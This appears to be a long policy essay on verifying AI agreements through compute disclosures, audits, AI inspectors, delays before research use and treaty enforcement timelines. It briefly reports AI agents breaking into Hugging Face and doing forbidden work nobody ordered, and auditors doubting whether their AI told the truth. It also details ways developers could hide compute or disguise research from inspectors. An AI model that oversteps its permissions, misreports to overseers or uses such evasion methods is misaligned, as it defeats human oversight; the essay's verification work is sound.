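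Safety research is harder to check, because most research mixes safety with capabilities and the company understands its own work better than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results from the 25%, with a few exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used this share for capabilities research would pay for all the computing and have to share the results with its competitors.

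Companies won't want to use their best production code in experiments they must publish, so they may learn less about their real models from the safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a 5% minimum and raising it as the rules improve. It also assumes the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the computing would, doubling the small share the rule allows.

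The customer share of inference could also end up serving the developer's training, because an outside firm could use the model to produce training data and sell it to the developer. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. That would be a real sacrifice for a company like Cursor, which improves its models by training on customers' reactions.

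### Dean and Larsen's four steps

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) returns to judging each job by its purpose. It proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check the disclosures.

The company first logs the chip type, chip-hours and time of every workload. For inference, it also logs the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output will be used in training. It keeps the conversation too, unless it has agreed with the customer not to store it. For a research job, it logs the owner, the code and the datasets.

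An inspector would probably find the links between jobs most useful. When an agent launches an experiment, the company records the link in the entries for both. In the bug example, the researcher's request would lead to a training job on the developer's own chips, while the start-up's would not. But if a researcher copies the agent's code into an experiment by hand, the two entries may not be linked.

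The company then uses both AI and people to classify the work. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, preparing training data, training stronger models, and any internal inference that supports these. The company also estimates how much of its computing capacity is idle because of spare chips, breakdowns or new equipment that isn't running yet.

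Different chips have to be converted to a common unit first, and the conversion can change the result. Suppose a company uses 100,000 older chips for customers and 50,000 newer ones, each twice as fast, for research. Research uses 33% of the chips but 50% of the computing power. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios so that others can check them.

The third step is to publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. The table applies Dean and Larsen's example to a fleet of 200,000 equal chips. The last column shows a possible division if the company moved most of its computing away from capabilities research.

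| Use of computing | Example disclosure | Chips out of 200,000 | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 128,000 | 19% |
| Customer work that also feeds into training | 2% | 4,000 | 1% |
| Serving other customers | 19% | 38,000 | 51% |
| Software that watches for misuse | 4% | 8,000 | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 8,000 | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 14,000 | 7% |

Along with the shares, the company would publish its method, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used. A mislabelled project using 800 of the category's 8,000 chips would have a 96% chance of being among the 30, while one using 80 chips would have a 26% chance. Someone would still have to notice from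 the description that the project was in the wrong category.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the disclosure in documents that carry penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later move to financial reports or a new law with stronger liability. Executives could still lie, and staff could hide work from them. But a chief executive who is liable for the figures has a good reason to check them.

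In the fourth step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides this into checking that the computing the auditor can see went where the company claims and checking that there is no other computing. Current audits are a weak basis for either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in older industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that can withstand deception, and a rival state would presumably want the highest level.

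### What a 6% error could hide

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to get around it. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even with those incentives. If this means 6% of all the company's computing, a company with 200,000 chips could use 12,000 of them for something other than what it reported.

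At the speeds assumed earlier, 12,000 chips could pre-train another model like the example in about 29 days. They could instead run the example model on about 170,000 programming tasks a day that would each take a person an hour, which is the daily work of about 21,000 people on eight-hour shifts. DeepSeek's R1 took 147,000 chip-hours of further training, which 12,000 similar chips could complete in about 12 hours.

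Whether 6% is acceptable depends on the rule. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a cap of 15% on capabilities work. That would allow 30,000 of the 200,000 chips, and a company that hid another 12,000 could use 42,000. This is 40% more than an honest competitor would have, but less than a third of the 132,000 in the example disclosure, so the cap would still slow the company down a great deal. If the rule were a complete ban on some activity, such as using a certain model for research, 12,000 hidden chips could defeat much of the ban's purpose.

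The 6% figure is an estimate, and nobody has yet tested the system against a determined cheat. Larsen and Dean say they published quickly because the matter is urgent, and that they are not very confident in any one detail. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, though it would give governments time to agree on something more lasting.

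The example company also reports 14,000 idle chips, more than the whole 6%. An auditor could check many of these with simple power readings, since an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. This is much easier than telling training from inference.

### Checking a delay before research use

An inspector could use the same records to verify a delay between finishing a model and using it for AI research, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, describe a rule that lets a company do AI research only with models above a minimum age, set in months. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests nine months.

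Suppose a developer finishes a new model on 1 March and has agreed to wait 60 days. An auditor could check this as follows:

1. The developer records a hash of the new weights on 1 March, so that everyone agrees which model the rule covers.
2. The auditor searches the internal inference records up to 30 April for that model. Only permitted uses, such as safety tests, should appear.
3. For each research job in that period, the auditor follows the links back to the agent that started it and checks that the agent ran an older model.
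4. The auditor looks for ways that work by the new model could have come in from outside, for example through a contractor's customer account.
5. Finally, the auditor compares the total chip-hours in the records with what the company's chips could have supplied.

Most of this involves searching for a named model, which gives a much clearer answer than searching for a purpose. Inspectors could also recompute some of the research agents' answers with the older model.

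The fourth check is harder. Lifland notes that auditors would have to make sure that the company wasn't receiving the results of AI research done by a publicly available model, or using another developer's models instead. The problem gets worse if customers receive the new model before the developer's own researchers may use it. The AI Futures Project expects a nine-month rule to lead developers to release models to customers first, and welcomes this because the public would have more time to adapt. But thousands of outside users could then do AI research with the model, and an auditor would have to trace any results that reached the company.

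A delay that covered every internal use would be simpler to verify, because any log entry for internal use of the new model would show a violation. But it would also stop the developer from testing the model for dangerous behaviour. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, and would drop them if companies abused them. With any of these exceptions, an inspector would again need to know what the model was being used for.

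### Disputed work and missing records

Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition of capabilities research. A team that makes inference cheaper for customers also makes research agents cheaper to run. A team that writes tests of dangerous abilities may produce tasks and graders that work well for reinforcement learning. They argue that the exact boundary matters little, as long as a company can't get large gains in capabilities from the computing it labels as something else.

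In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set out what a definition would have to achieve. Cutting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their projects to avoid it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these conditions, but then a company would gain nothing under a cap on capabilities activities by moving its chips to safety research or to serving customers.

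As a compromise, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They also treat activities that need little computing as negligible. This is sensible for a cap, but it suits automated research less well, because a few agents could find an important improvement with very little computing. The company would still need chips to test the improvement and to train the next model.

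The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a narrower approach. Governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Above a threshold, companies would have incentives to move computing and staff to other work, such as serving customers. A shorter list of risky research would leave more ordinary research alone, but it would give companies more reason to argue that a project isn't on it.

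A company can also do research on chips that don't appear in its accounts, for example by renting them through a partner or paying another firm to run experiments. The accounts might still be accurate for every chip they include. Dean and Larsen consider this one of the most worrying problems because it can happen without anyone explicitly lying. They recommend that each disclosure state explicitly that the company doesn't do this, so that a company that did would have to lie to hide it. That would deter a company that fears its own country's courts. But a government that had approved the arrangement could protect the company, so a rival country would need its own count of the chips there.

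The company never stores some conversations, because many business customers don't want their data kept. For these conversations, Dean and Larsen's log leaves out the text but still contains the account, the model, the time and the number of tokens. An inspector could tell from these details that a small law firm had suddenly used as much computing as a research laboratory, but not what a large software company did with its tokens. Software could classify each conversation while it was happening and keep only the label, but nobody could check later whether the label was right.

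Unstored data also limits the network taps described in the previous section, because inspectors can check only traffic the developer kept. If customers whose data is not stored were left out of the sample, a dishonest developer would have an obvious place to hide its research.

### AI inspectors in a sealed room

In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of his working draft on verification, Cankaya expects that published totals, such as the share of computing used for training, will not be enough to tell whether a state is secretly developing AI. He wants AI inspectors to read evidence about individual workloads, down to the tokens.

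The reading would take place in the sealed room. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a similar design, in which an auditing computer reproduces an answer and can then run any analysis on the text, for example to check that it contains no instructions for building a bomb. If the text passes, only a signed message saying so leaves the room.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang preferred AI to human inspectors because people might leak what they learn. Lawfare adds that both sides can examine a program in advance to make sure it keeps and transmits only what they have agreed. That argument works best for short, simple programs, because nobody can read a large AI model's weights and work out everything it might do. The narrow output and the comparison between each side's computers therefore have to provide most of the protection. The operators can also wipe an AI inspector's memory when it finishes.

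To identify a request's purpose, the AI would need more than the request itself. It could read the whole job, follow links to other jobs, and check whether the code ended up in a customer's shop or the developer's training software. Keyword searches would not be enough, because the start-up and the research division in the bug example would use the same technical terms.

METR has already tried something like this on a large scale, using AI to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million fragments of files from a message board. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse them and needed OpenAI to raise its usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

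That comes to at most about $300 per transcript. Reading 3,000 similar transcripts a day would cost up to about $900,000, which two governments could easily afford, and most customers' requests are far shorter. Reliability is the bigger concern. Hall and Thompson report that METR's investigators still had doubts at the end about whether their AI had told them the truth about the other agents. METR also knew that the incident it was reconstructing had happened, while an inspector looking for secret research would have to decide whether there was any.

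Whether a model is on a list of permitted models has a definite answer, but deciding what a piece of work was for takes judgement, which produces false alarms. Suppose AI inspectors read 3,000 requests a day, of which three (0.1%) are forbidden research. If the inspectors catch 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, they will raise about three correct alarms and 30 false ones each day. A single daily verdict for the whole sample would then almost always be "violation", and a state that had cheated could point to the earlier false alarms.

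Inspectors could have two different AI systems read each request and raise an alarm only if both flagged it. If the systems' errors were independent, false alarms would fall to about one every three days. But AI systems trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the actual drop would be smaller. Inspectors could also wait for a pattern, such as many suspicious jobs linked to the same project, before raising an alarm. This would make research on the scale of a whole laboratory much easier to spot than a single odd request, but could miss a small project.

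Someone also has to decide what an alarm means. A Georgetown Security Studies Review article on biological weapons argues that AI should support the people who assess treaty compliance and never be the main judge. The same caution seems right here, since a mistaken verdict could contribute to an attack on a data center. But a human judge has to see the evidence, and the sealed room exists to keep people from seeing it. Cankaya suggests that in a dispute the room could release only the hashes of the suspicious data. The two states could then agree on further steps, which might end with a few people from both sides reading the disputed text inside the room.

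His draft also makes a good case for checking old records again. A cheat may know how to fool today's AI inspectors, but would also have to fool every later version for as long as the records exist. Suppose a developer disguised research requests as customer work in 2027. A better inspector in 2029 might recognise them by comparing them with the methods used in the developer's next model. For this to be fair, the states would have to judge old work by the rules that applied at the time. Otherwise a new and stricter inspector could find violations in work that both sides had accepted.

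### What people know

Staff usually know why they are doing their work, so they are unusually good sources on its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to use what people know: protected whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence work by the states themselves. None of these needs new hardware, and the first two are relatively simple, so states could begin with little preparation, which is useful because the technical tools are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, predicts that a pause on training today would mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites.

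A whistleblower program would give staff a confidential way to report violations of a narrow set of rules. Its success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If people decided independently, the formula for random checks would apply here too. If 100 researchers know about a secret project and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87%, compared with 18% if only ten know. Automation therefore weakens this kind of evidence, because a secret project that once needed hundreds of researchers may later need a few managers and many agents. People also don't decide independently. One arrest could silence everyone else, and a government can choose loyal staff for its secret projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore includes ways to protect whistleblowers from their own state.

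Interviewers can look for inconsistencies, for example by asking several researchers separately what a project did in March and comparing the answers with the log. If 8,000 chips are logged as testing safety measures but nobody on the safety team has heard of the project, the auditor can investigate it further. But well-prepared staff can lie, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that better lie detectors would be open to abuse.

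The AI Futures Project thinks interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough within one country if the penalties were harsh. It would still prefer auditors who work inside the company with about as much access as a privileged employee. These auditors could attend meetings, talk to researchers over lunch and notice when a team stopped discussing its work, none of which appears in a log. Over time, though, the auditors may come to rely on the company's explanations or hope to work there.

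Rival states would also have to decide who supplies the resident inspectors. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. Agreements among several states used a treaty body or another outside organisation for nearly half of their mechanisms. Under the usual two-state model, Chinese inspectors would therefore be stationed at American companies and American inspectors at Chinese ones. Both states might prefer a neutral body, but the AI Futures Project expects them to find it hard to agree on one.

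A state's intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit staff as informants or break into computers without its rival's agreement. But the state may be unable to show others its evidence without exposing its sources, so the rival can easily deny an accusation.

### The cost to privacy and trade secrets

Competitors could use even the published shares in the example disclosure to work out how heavily a company was investing in research and to follow changes in its customer business every two weeks. Descriptions of research projects would reveal more. Most companies would find this uncomfortable but bearable, especially if every competitor had to disclose the same information.

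The detailed log is much more sensitive. Even without conversations, it would show which hospitals, banks and government departments used which model, when and how much, which a foreign intelligence service would find valuable. The research entries contain code and datasets, so a thief who stole them might not need the model's weights. Under an agreement, the developer could keep the log, a domestic auditor could search it on the premises, and the other state could receive only totals and the verdicts from the sealed room. The other state would then have to rely on the random samples to check whether the domestic auditor was honest.

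Storing records for longer makes later checks more useful, but it also makes a theft more damaging. A state could ask for ten years of records so that better AI inspectors could check them later, but the developer would then have to protect ten years of customers' conversations and its own research. Encryption would limit the damage from a theft unless the thieves also got the keys.

Disputes over commercial secrets are one reason negotiators never agreed on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, according to War on the Rocks, which also cites disagreements over biodefense and export controls. AI companies would have at least as much to protect, since a few pages of notes on how to train a model could save a competitor months of experiments.

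The AI Futures Project suggests a more radical remedy, an international agreement to publish all AI research. Verification would become easier, and companies would have less reason to race because their competitors would see every discovery. But a leading state would give up much of its lead, and publishing research wouldn't protect the privacy of customers whose conversations are in the records.

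A government with access to its country's AI conversations could also misuse the system against its own people, searching for dissidents as easily as for secret research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends limiting checks to large-scale computing, which it defines as thousands of chips over several months, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The size limit would exempt small companies and universities but not customers of the largest AI services, because their conversations run on the same chips that inspectors most want to examine.

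## Should an agreement cover training, inference or research use, and would a breach be caught in time?

Two states have to decide what to limit before they choose inspectors or instruments. Proposals range from capping the size of training runs to having foreign inspectors read a company's internal messages.

### Limiting only the size of training runs

A limit on training is attractive mainly because both sides can measure it. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and inspectors can estimate its size from the hardware without reading anyone's prompts. Arms treaties have often used numerical limits for similar reasons, since a number leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "destabilising weapon". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of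 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

But a fixed ceiling on training computing permits better models every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the ceiling would, after two years, produce a model that originally needed about nine times as much computing. A single invention can have a similar effect. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years.

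*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raised a worry similar to Ord's, that governments in the United States, Europe, Britain and China were basing their rules on large pre-training runs just as companies were turning to longer reasoning during use.

The parties could lower the compute ceiling every year. But if they cut it threefold each year, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would drop to 10^22 in a little over six years, and inspectors would have to find and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If the agreement lets a developer use its certified model for AI research, agents running on that model can also look for the improvements that make the ceiling obsolete.

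### Allowing only inference at first

AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a much stricter deal. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, all AI research becomes public, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Under the verification plan, monitored chips can at first run only inference on permitted models, and verified training comes later.

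A rule that allows inference but bans all training is easy to state and leaves no dispute about how much training is too much. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives "only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a claim that a developer could prove. Customers could keep using existing models. David (in Somerville) adds that if a training pause had shut data centers down, verification tools would let them turn back on, so the closer the tools are to ready, the less a treaty would cost.

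*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests measures that governments might introduce within about a year. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, before a developer could upload newly trained weights to the servers that use them. Another is to recompute outputs closely enough to cut the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%. Either would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and the article's guess is that developers would need at least a year to find a way round them. By then governments would have had two years to develop something better.

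That would be useful time, but the guess assumes that AI doesn't rapidly speed up research. An inference-only agreement lets a developer run as many research agents as its chips can support, and those agents could work on new training methods that fit the restrictions. Amodo Design's early tests also imply that wiping one tray of chips takes about 43 minutes, not counting its disks, which is too slow to do "every few minutes".

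In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into verifying only inference. She doesn't call that approach useless, nor does she want everyone to switch to verifying training, which she considers arguably harder. Verifying training would, however, let some training continue.

Her caution applies to rollouts, which a developer could generate openly and then train on at a small hidden site. A complete ban on training would also stop safety training and routine corrections, and companies would press for exemptions. Once the agreement allowed small fine-tuning jobs, inspectors would again have to measure how much training was taking place.

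Supporters of the sequence can answer that the ban on training only has to last until states can verify training too. That works if someone pays to develop that verification while the ban is in force. Otherwise the ban may last much longer than the parties intended, or collapse when one of them loses patience.

### Restricting research as well

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. They have drafted a full treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades.

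The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can examine all the code and data. Developers may use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

Post-training has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with weights that anyone can download. A treaty can't stop people from running those models, but it could limit how much they change them.

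The example model took 12 times as much computing as the draft allows for a new model. If it already existed, its developer could keep running it and train it further within the lower ceiling. That ceiling allows 125 billion rollout tokens, an eighth of the trillion-token run. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would use 6% of the computing that triggers monitoring. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, at a rough guess of 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, would have needed approval but stayed well below the ceiling. The draft would block the largest changes to a certified model but allow some that greatly improve its mathematics.

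To make these limits enforceable, the draft requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. They would reach the post-training ceiling in 73 days, so a hidden group of that size is a bigger problem for the post-training rule than for the rule on new models.

The most controversial part is the restriction on research, which covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that AI progress comes from both computing and algorithms, so limiting only one would let it continue through the other. If the computing needed to reach a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a training run at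 their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP could match the example model after a little over two years.

The draft relies on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations, though critics will say that nobody can police ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Two determined governments could keep track of that many people. But the estimate dates from 2025, and inspectors learn less from interviews as AI agents take over researchers' work.

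The draft says it is unclear how difficult monitoring inference would be, and that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. As of August 2025, it says, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence substantially through inference. It adds that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, governments must control inference as well as training. Agents have since taken on a large share of the work at the leading companies, so a treaty signed now would need the inference controls that the draft mostly aimed to avoid.

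The draft is also weak on better scaffolds. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes those that don't change the weights, such as prompting, though its commentary says the research ban should cover better algorithms for inference. If inspectors can't get enough assurance about what chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. That is a safe default for people who fear extinction, but a country that depended on AI services would find it very hard to accept.

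### Acting only when automated research crosses a threshold

The IFP proposal, which sets thresholds for risky kinds of automated research, would require less of companies today. IFP considers the risks serious but uncertain, and doesn't want governments to slow useful innovation unnecessarily. Above a threshold, companies could move computing and staff to making models safer, preparing society for them, or serving customers.

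A conditional rule lets people with different forecasts agree on a response. Someone who expects automation to bring only modest gains can accept a strict rule for an explosion because they don't expect the rule to apply. IFP acknowledges that research under such a rule might still advance much faster than it does today.

It is hard to tell when the condition has been met. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. If the threshold were a doubling of the pace, METR's later study of Anthropic would not settle whether it had been met either, because its estimates ranged from below a doubling to above it. The amount of computing that agents use for research would be easier to measure, but a rule based on it would catch wasteful research and miss efficient research.

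A threshold also leaves less time to respond when progress is faster. IFP asks how long policymakers would have if capabilities keep growing exponentially. It wants the government to prepare now, with prototypes of verification tools, a fully verifiable data center and joint guidelines with China. That preparation would also be useful under any of the other proposals.

### Putting inspectors inside the companies now

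AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that states don't have to wait for new technology to slow AI development. Under the "whole-lab inspection" it describes, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, suggested the article's premise.

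Inspectors would start with systems the companies already have. According to the article, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and log experiments. To enforce a limit on automated research, inspectors could look first at the jobs that used the most computing, find out what those jobs were for, and question the people who ran them. Inspectors could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision and stop the agents from launching training runs. For post-training, inspectors could measure a model before and after, and look at what its new training tasks were meant to teach.

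This would fill many of the gaps that sensors and recomputation leave, because it would give inspectors direct evidence of purpose. One objection is that each country would be giving its trade secrets to its rival. AI Frontiers replies that a determined state can steal them anyway, because employees change jobs and talk to friends, spies can bribe or threaten staff, and hackers can break into the networks.

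That reply is only partly convincing. A spy gets some of the secrets, often late and without knowing what is missing, while an inspector with full access could get nearly all of them at once. The country with more secrets would also lose more. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Those tools are not ready, so the choice in practice may be between accepting some leakage now and waiting. AI Frontiers itself presents inspectors as a way to gain years to develop better technology.

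Inspectors also can't visit a laboratory they don't know about. AI Frontiers proposes comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips that companies declare, then checking satellite images and electricity use. These checks should reveal 50,000 missing chips more easily than 500.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a US-Chinese group, are more cautious about what states can do now. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published in November, discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Human inspectors would presumably belong to the first, cryptographic proofs of inference to the second and network taps to the third. Shih and colleagues believe verification could help the two countries cooperate on shared risks, but they say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding practical arrangements acceptable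 to both sides will take more research, testing and discussions with officials and companies.

### What each rule would mean for the example model

Inspectors could enforce any of the other four proposals. The table shows what those proposals would allow the example model's developer to do after certification, assuming the model existed before the agreement.

| Rule | Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | Trillion-token reinforcement learning run | Moving the model from customers to AI research |
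|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on pre-training only | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Inference only | Banned | Banned | Allowed, unless a separate rule limits use |
| Scher and colleagues | Allowed without monitoring | Banned, at eight times the ceiling | Banned or monitored if the agents do restricted research |
| IFP | Allowed below the threshold | Allowed below the threshold | Allowed below the threshold, discouraged above it |

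A limit on training alone does not address the last column, and a limit on inference alone does little unless it also restricts what the model is used for. An agreement meant to prevent an intelligence recursion therefore has to cover research use in some form. A delay before a company may use a new model for research would be a reasonable start, because it is easier to check than the purpose of every job. Once the delay has passed for a certified model, the parties would still need to limit how much computing goes to research agents.

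### Would inspectors find out in time?

Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips and breaks the agreement the day after an inspection. It could do so in three ways:

- It fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens and installs a new scaffold. The training takes 25 minutes on 1,000 chips, and the engineering takes perhaps a few days.
- It starts the trillion-token run on 3,000 chips. At 10% of the chips' peak speed, this takes 31 days.
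- It moves 1,000 chips from customers to research agents. At the speeds assumed earlier, the agents attempt about 14,000 hour-long tasks a day from the start.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, when a state catches a breach and complains, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they based this procedure, allows ten days for an explanation. If the other side isn't satisfied, it can ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours of the order.

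The draft sets no deadline for ordering the inspection, completing it or deciding what to do about the result. Suppose these steps take three, seven and five days. Adding the five days for an explanation and one for access brings the response to 21 days. The table adds this to the longest time a breach could continue before each kind of check raised an alarm.

| Check | Latest alarm | Decision | Trillion-token run at that point | Research tasks attempted |
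|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly inspection | Day 365 | Day 386 | Finished almost a year earlier | 5.4 million |
| Two-weekly disclosure | Day 14 | Day 35 | Finished 4 days earlier | 490,000 |
| Continuous monitoring | Day 1 | Day 22 | 71% complete | 310,000 |

In every case, the fine-tuned model would be in use long before the decision. The table also assumes that each check works, which is optimistic for research use because no sensor can recognise such use and auditors may misjudge what a job was for.

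A yearly inspection is too slow. A surprise visit would help a little, but a single visit on a random day would have only about an 8% chance of falling within the 31-day run. Inspectors could still find the run later in old records, which might lead to a penalty, but the developer would already have the new model.

Continuous monitoring does only moderately better than disclosure every two weeks. It brings the decision forward by 13 days, and halving the length of the response would save almost as much. Even a decision on day 22 might come too late to matter. If the run followed the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues found, and was long enough to reach 90% of the possible gain, the developer would already have about nine-tenths of the improvement it hoped for.

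A real investigation could take much longer than a week. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to estimate how much the company's progress had accelerated, even though Anthropic was cooperating. If an inspection took that long, the decision would come on day 92 even under continuous monitoring.

A larger breach is more likely to be caught in time. A run proportionally as large as Cursor's retraining of Kimi would keep 20,000 chips busy for more than three months. If disclosures were made every two weeks and the response took another three weeks, the run would be only about a third complete by the end of the response.

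States could gain time by freezing disputed work while they investigate. The draft treaty already lets its technical body pause a monitored training run that shows worrying capabilities, and an agreement could extend this power to any job that sets off an alarm. At $2 per chip-hour, freezing 3,000 chips for three weeks would cost about $3 million, which the other side could refund if the alarm was false. A state's refusal to accept such a cheap pause would be better evidence of cheating than the original alarm.

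Stopping prohibited work does not undo what it has already produced. A developer can delete new weights but may have kept a copy, and its researchers will remember any better training method they found. Much of the value of detection therefore comes from deterring breaches.

### When does the chance of detection deter?

The rule that Cankaya borrowed from cryptography fits a cheat that keeps its gains even after being caught. Detection deters when:

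chance of being caught × penalty > gain

Suppose a company expects to gain $10 billion from secret research and would lose $50 billion if caught. It would break even at a 20% chance of detection and lose money on average at anything higher. Several imperfect checks can together reach that level. Three independent checks that each had a 40% chance of catching the breach would together have a 78% chance.

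Now suppose a government believes that a lasting lead in AI is worth $10 trillion and that the worst penalty would cost it $1 trillion. Even certain detection would not deter it, because it would come out $9 trillion ahead. The other side has to be able to take away the gain by stopping the project in time. The condition becomes:

chance of being stopped in time > gain / (gain + penalty)

In this example the chance must be above 91%. The numbers are invented, but they show why rivals worry about delays that a domestic regulator could tolerate. A fine can still deter a company if it arrives a year after the offence, but an attack on a data center after the same delay would probably be too late to prevent the lead.

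The size of the penalty also affects whether a state cheats. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual deal. Trade restrictions could also punish a later breach, but they hurt both sides, so a state considering cheating may doubt that its rival would keep them up for long. A fairer deal might deter cheating better than a harsher penalty, since a state that expects to stay behind forever has more to gain from breaking the agreement.

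### Ambiguous alarms are dangerous when the response is sabotage

A state that responds quickly to alarms will sometimes respond to false ones. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any month that the rival is cheating, and that the monitors raise an alarm in 90% of the months with cheating and 5% of the months without. In 1,000 months there would be 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27% of alarms would be real. A state that sabotaged a data center after every alarm would attack an innocent project almost three times out of four.

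An inspection would improve these odds considerably. If it confirmed 90% of the real breaches and cleared 90% of the false alarms, about 16 correct alarms and five false ones would remain, so 77% of confirmed alarms would be real. But the inspection would take the three weeks shown in the timeline, and the cheating may continue during that time.

An earlier AI Frontiers article on MAIM explains how this pressure could end in an attack. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was close to superintelligence. They could wait for better information, but if they were right, waiting might mean permanent defeat. Chinese officials would know that the Americans were thinking this way and might decide to strike first, and the Americans would know that they might.

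According to the article, rivals probably could not observe each other well enough to avoid such mistakes. They can see chips and data centers but not new algorithms, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials even though the United States had watched Chinese AI closely for years. Advances might also come in sudden jumps and at many sites, and each side could spread false information about its progress. The spying that MAIM depends on could raise tensions, because an agent monitoring a project can also steal from it. The article still describes MAIM as a useful starting point and recommends using more kinds of evidence and setting clear thresholds for action.

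Certificates and inspections would supply some of that evidence. But a certificate could also make a state more likely to mistake a permitted change for deception. If the state has relied on the certificate for a year and then discovers that the model is doing AI research, it may assume that the developer planned to deceive it from the start, even though the change could have been an ordinary business decision that broke no rule. Agreeing in advance which changes are allowed, and how a developer should announce them, would make that misunderstanding less likely.

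A rival that correctly detects a breach may still blame the wrong party. A company may have broken the rules without telling its government, a customer may have misused rented chips, or thieves may have run stolen weights. AI agents can also do forbidden work that nobody ordered, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. If the rival treated each of these as a decision by the government, it would punish people who might have been willing to help.

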